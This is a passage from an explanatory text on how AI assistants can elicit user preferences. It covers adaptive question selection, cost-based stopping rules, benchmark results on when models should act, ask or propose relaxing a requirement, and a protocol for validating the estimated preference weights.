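The last two rows show why the source of the noise matters. People make the most errors comparing two options when the options are close, and choosing questions by information gain already avoids those comparisons. If the person's weights vary, they may be sure of their answer today and still give a different one tomorrow, so asking an easy question does not solve the problem.

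Adaptive methods were always ahead of random questions before preferences changed. Afterwards, they kept choosing questions based partly on answers that no longer applied. With ten attributes and a late change, they often failed to overtake random questions within the 50 comparisons. Random selection doesn't depend on earlier answers, although its estimates also include the outdated ones.

No people took part in these simulations, so the results show what would happen under each condition but not how often the conditions occur. They suggest that adaptive questioning is reasonable when a person knows what they prefer and the list of attributes is nearly complete. For an unfamiliar dilemma with many attributes, a designer should have evidence that adaptive questions work better than random ones before relying on them.

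Keswani and colleagues suggest ignoring the first few answers, or giving them less weight, if preferences are likely to settle during the session. This conflicts with the advice to keep every answer that influenced a later question. A designer can avoid the conflict by starting with a few fixed practice questions and not using the answers to choose later questions. The practice answers can then be safely discarded.

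### When another question costs more than it teaches

Bıyık and colleagues give each question a penalty, measured in bits like its information gain. The penalty might reflect how long the question takes to answer or how many similar ones the person has already seen. The system asks the question with the largest information gain minus penalty, and stops when this difference is negative for every available question.

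Suppose a weight is equally likely to be −1 or +1, and the largest available attribute difference is 3. The system asks a question only if its information gain exceeds 0.18 bits. The first question has an information gain of 0.72 bits, so the system asks it. The answer makes the system 95% sure of the sign. A second question would now provide only 0.16 bits, so the system stops.

The proof that this is the best time to stop relies on diminishing returns. A series of questions can never provide more information than the sum of what each would provide if the system asked it now. If no single question would provide enough information to justify asking it, no series of questions would either.

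This argument treats the later questions as fixed in advance, but an adaptive system can decide after each answer whether to continue. In the example, the second answer has a 9% chance of contradicting the first. The system would then be back at even odds, and a third question would again be worth 0.72 bits. Asking the second question and continuing only after a contradiction has an expected net benefit of about 0.03 bits, so stopping after the first answer is slightly too early. A designer can allow for this by asking one more question after the rule first recommends stopping, which also helps check the estimate.

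The cost can also favour isolating questions. In one set of simulations, Bıyık and colleagues used

cost = ε − largest attribute difference + second-largest attribute difference

where ε is a constant and every attribute is on a comparable scale. A question with a single difference of 2 costs ε − 2, while a question with two differences of 2 costs ε. The discount makes the system prefer questions in which one attribute stands out.

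Someone still has to choose ε. The researchers set it using 100 simulated users, based on when the estimates had stopped improving, then tested it on 100 others. In all four robot tasks, the rule stopped close to where total information minus total cost was highest. An assistant could set ε in a similar way from a pilot, or from the number of questions after which people start to give up.

When there is one target preference, the stopping rule should count only information about that preference. Otherwise, the assistant will keep asking about weights it does not need. The rule also depends on the choice model. If that model is wrong, the assistant can assign high confidence to a wrong weight and stop early.

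### Whether a question is needed at all

Sometimes the system already knows enough to act. Li, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Ask, Relax, or Act?*, a study from October 2026, set out when an assistant should ask:

- Act if at least one action is acceptable under every preference that the person might have.
- Ask if each possible preference has an acceptable action but no action is acceptable under all of them.
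- Propose relaxing a requirement if no action meets the person's requirements.

Suppose the assistant knows that the example user's weight for sources is between 0.75 and 1.75. If adding sources takes two extra minutes, a penalty of 0.5, the user will want them whatever the exact weight is, so the assistant should include them without asking. If it takes five extra minutes, a penalty of 1.25, the right choice depends on the weight, so a question is useful. If the user wants sources and a five-minute limit but no summary can satisfy both, learning the weight more precisely will not help, and the assistant should ask whether the limit can change.

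Li and colleagues tested language models on 4,320 problems about allocating objects, scheduling meetings, choosing apartments and matching pairs. The problems came in similar-looking pairs, and only one problem in each pair required asking a question or relaxing a requirement. GPT-6-Astra made the right decision on 92.6% of the problems and got both problems right in 85.6% of the pairs. Of its 321 errors, 303 were on problems where it should have acted without doing either. Claude-5-Sonnet made 551 errors, 468 of them on problems of this kind. Both models were good at detecting missing information but often failed to recognize that they did not need it.

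The required response format made a large difference. In a comparison on 2,160 of the problems, the researchers first specified exactly what a response must contain, then also asked the models for evidence, such as the best action under each possible preference.

| Model | Correct decisions, original instructions | With exact requirements | With requirements and evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6-Astra | 92.6% | 94.6% | 97.6% |
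| Claude-5-Sonnet | 85.7% | 90.6% | 94.2% |
| Gemini-3.1-Pro | 92.1% | 95.8% | 97.0% |

A designer can use the same technique by having the assistant write down what it would do for each plausible user before it asks a question. If the actions are all the same, it should not ask. In practice, it is hard to decide which users are plausible. In the problems about missing preferences, only one comparison was unknown, which left exactly two possibilities. A posterior gives some probability to almost every weight, so the designer has to choose a cutoff, for example by ignoring the least likely 5%.

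### A protocol for checking the estimate

An assistant's confidence in its estimate is a poor check, because it comes from the same model that may be wrong. A designer can instead test the estimate against answers to questions that were not chosen adaptively. With 20 questions per person, the designer might choose 12 adaptively, draw five at random and use three to repeat earlier questions.

1. **Repeat some questions.** The assistant asks an early question again near the end, with new summaries that have the same attribute differences, so that the user cannot answer from memory. Some reversals are normal. The running user would give the same answer twice to the sources contrast only 65% of the time, and to the comparison of summaries A and B 83% of the time. If people reverse themselves much more often than the model predicts, their answers are noisier than it assumes or their preferences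 have changed. Reversals that mostly go in one direction suggest a change.

2. **Include random questions.** These should come from the range of options that the assistant will face in use, including unusual combinations. The feeding robot that moved its spoon behind people's heads had passed a test made up of familiar movements. The assistant should not use the answers to choose later questions, so that it can safely leave them out of the first estimate.

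3. **Predict the held-out choices.** The assistant estimates the weights from the other answers and predicts the random ones. Even perfect weights would predict the running user's answer to the sources contrast only 78% of the time, so the designer should compare the success rate with the rate that the model expects. Five answers from one person can reveal only a gross failure. If four of the five predictions are right, the true rate could be anywhere from 28% to 99%. With 100 people and 500 answers, the margin is about 3.5 percentage points.

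4. **Compare with a simple baseline.** One useful baseline is an estimate from the same number of random questions, which the designer can test by assigning people to one method or the other. Another is a single set of weights for everyone. In the PRISM data, personal information barely improved on this second baseline. The designer should also try a crude rule such as "always pick the shorter summary". If the adaptive estimate does not beat these, its extra complexity is not worthwhile.

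5. **Refit without assuming that attributes are independent.** The designer adds a term for a likely interaction, such as sources with length, and estimates the weights again from all the answers. If the new model predicts held-out choices better, or the weight for sources changes by more than its margin of error, the original estimate holds only for some backgrounds. The assistant should then ask the sources contrast in both short and long summaries. This step depends on the random questions, because a sequence with one fixed background contains no information about interactions. The designer can also refit with a higher noise level to see whether the conclusion survives.

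An assistant that can ask each user only ten questions cannot run all these checks on everyone. The designer should run the full protocol on a pilot group, then give each later user one or two random questions and pool the results. Ordinary use provides further evidence without requiring more questions. If the assistant has concluded that a user wants sources but the user keeps deleting them, it should reconsider that conclusion.
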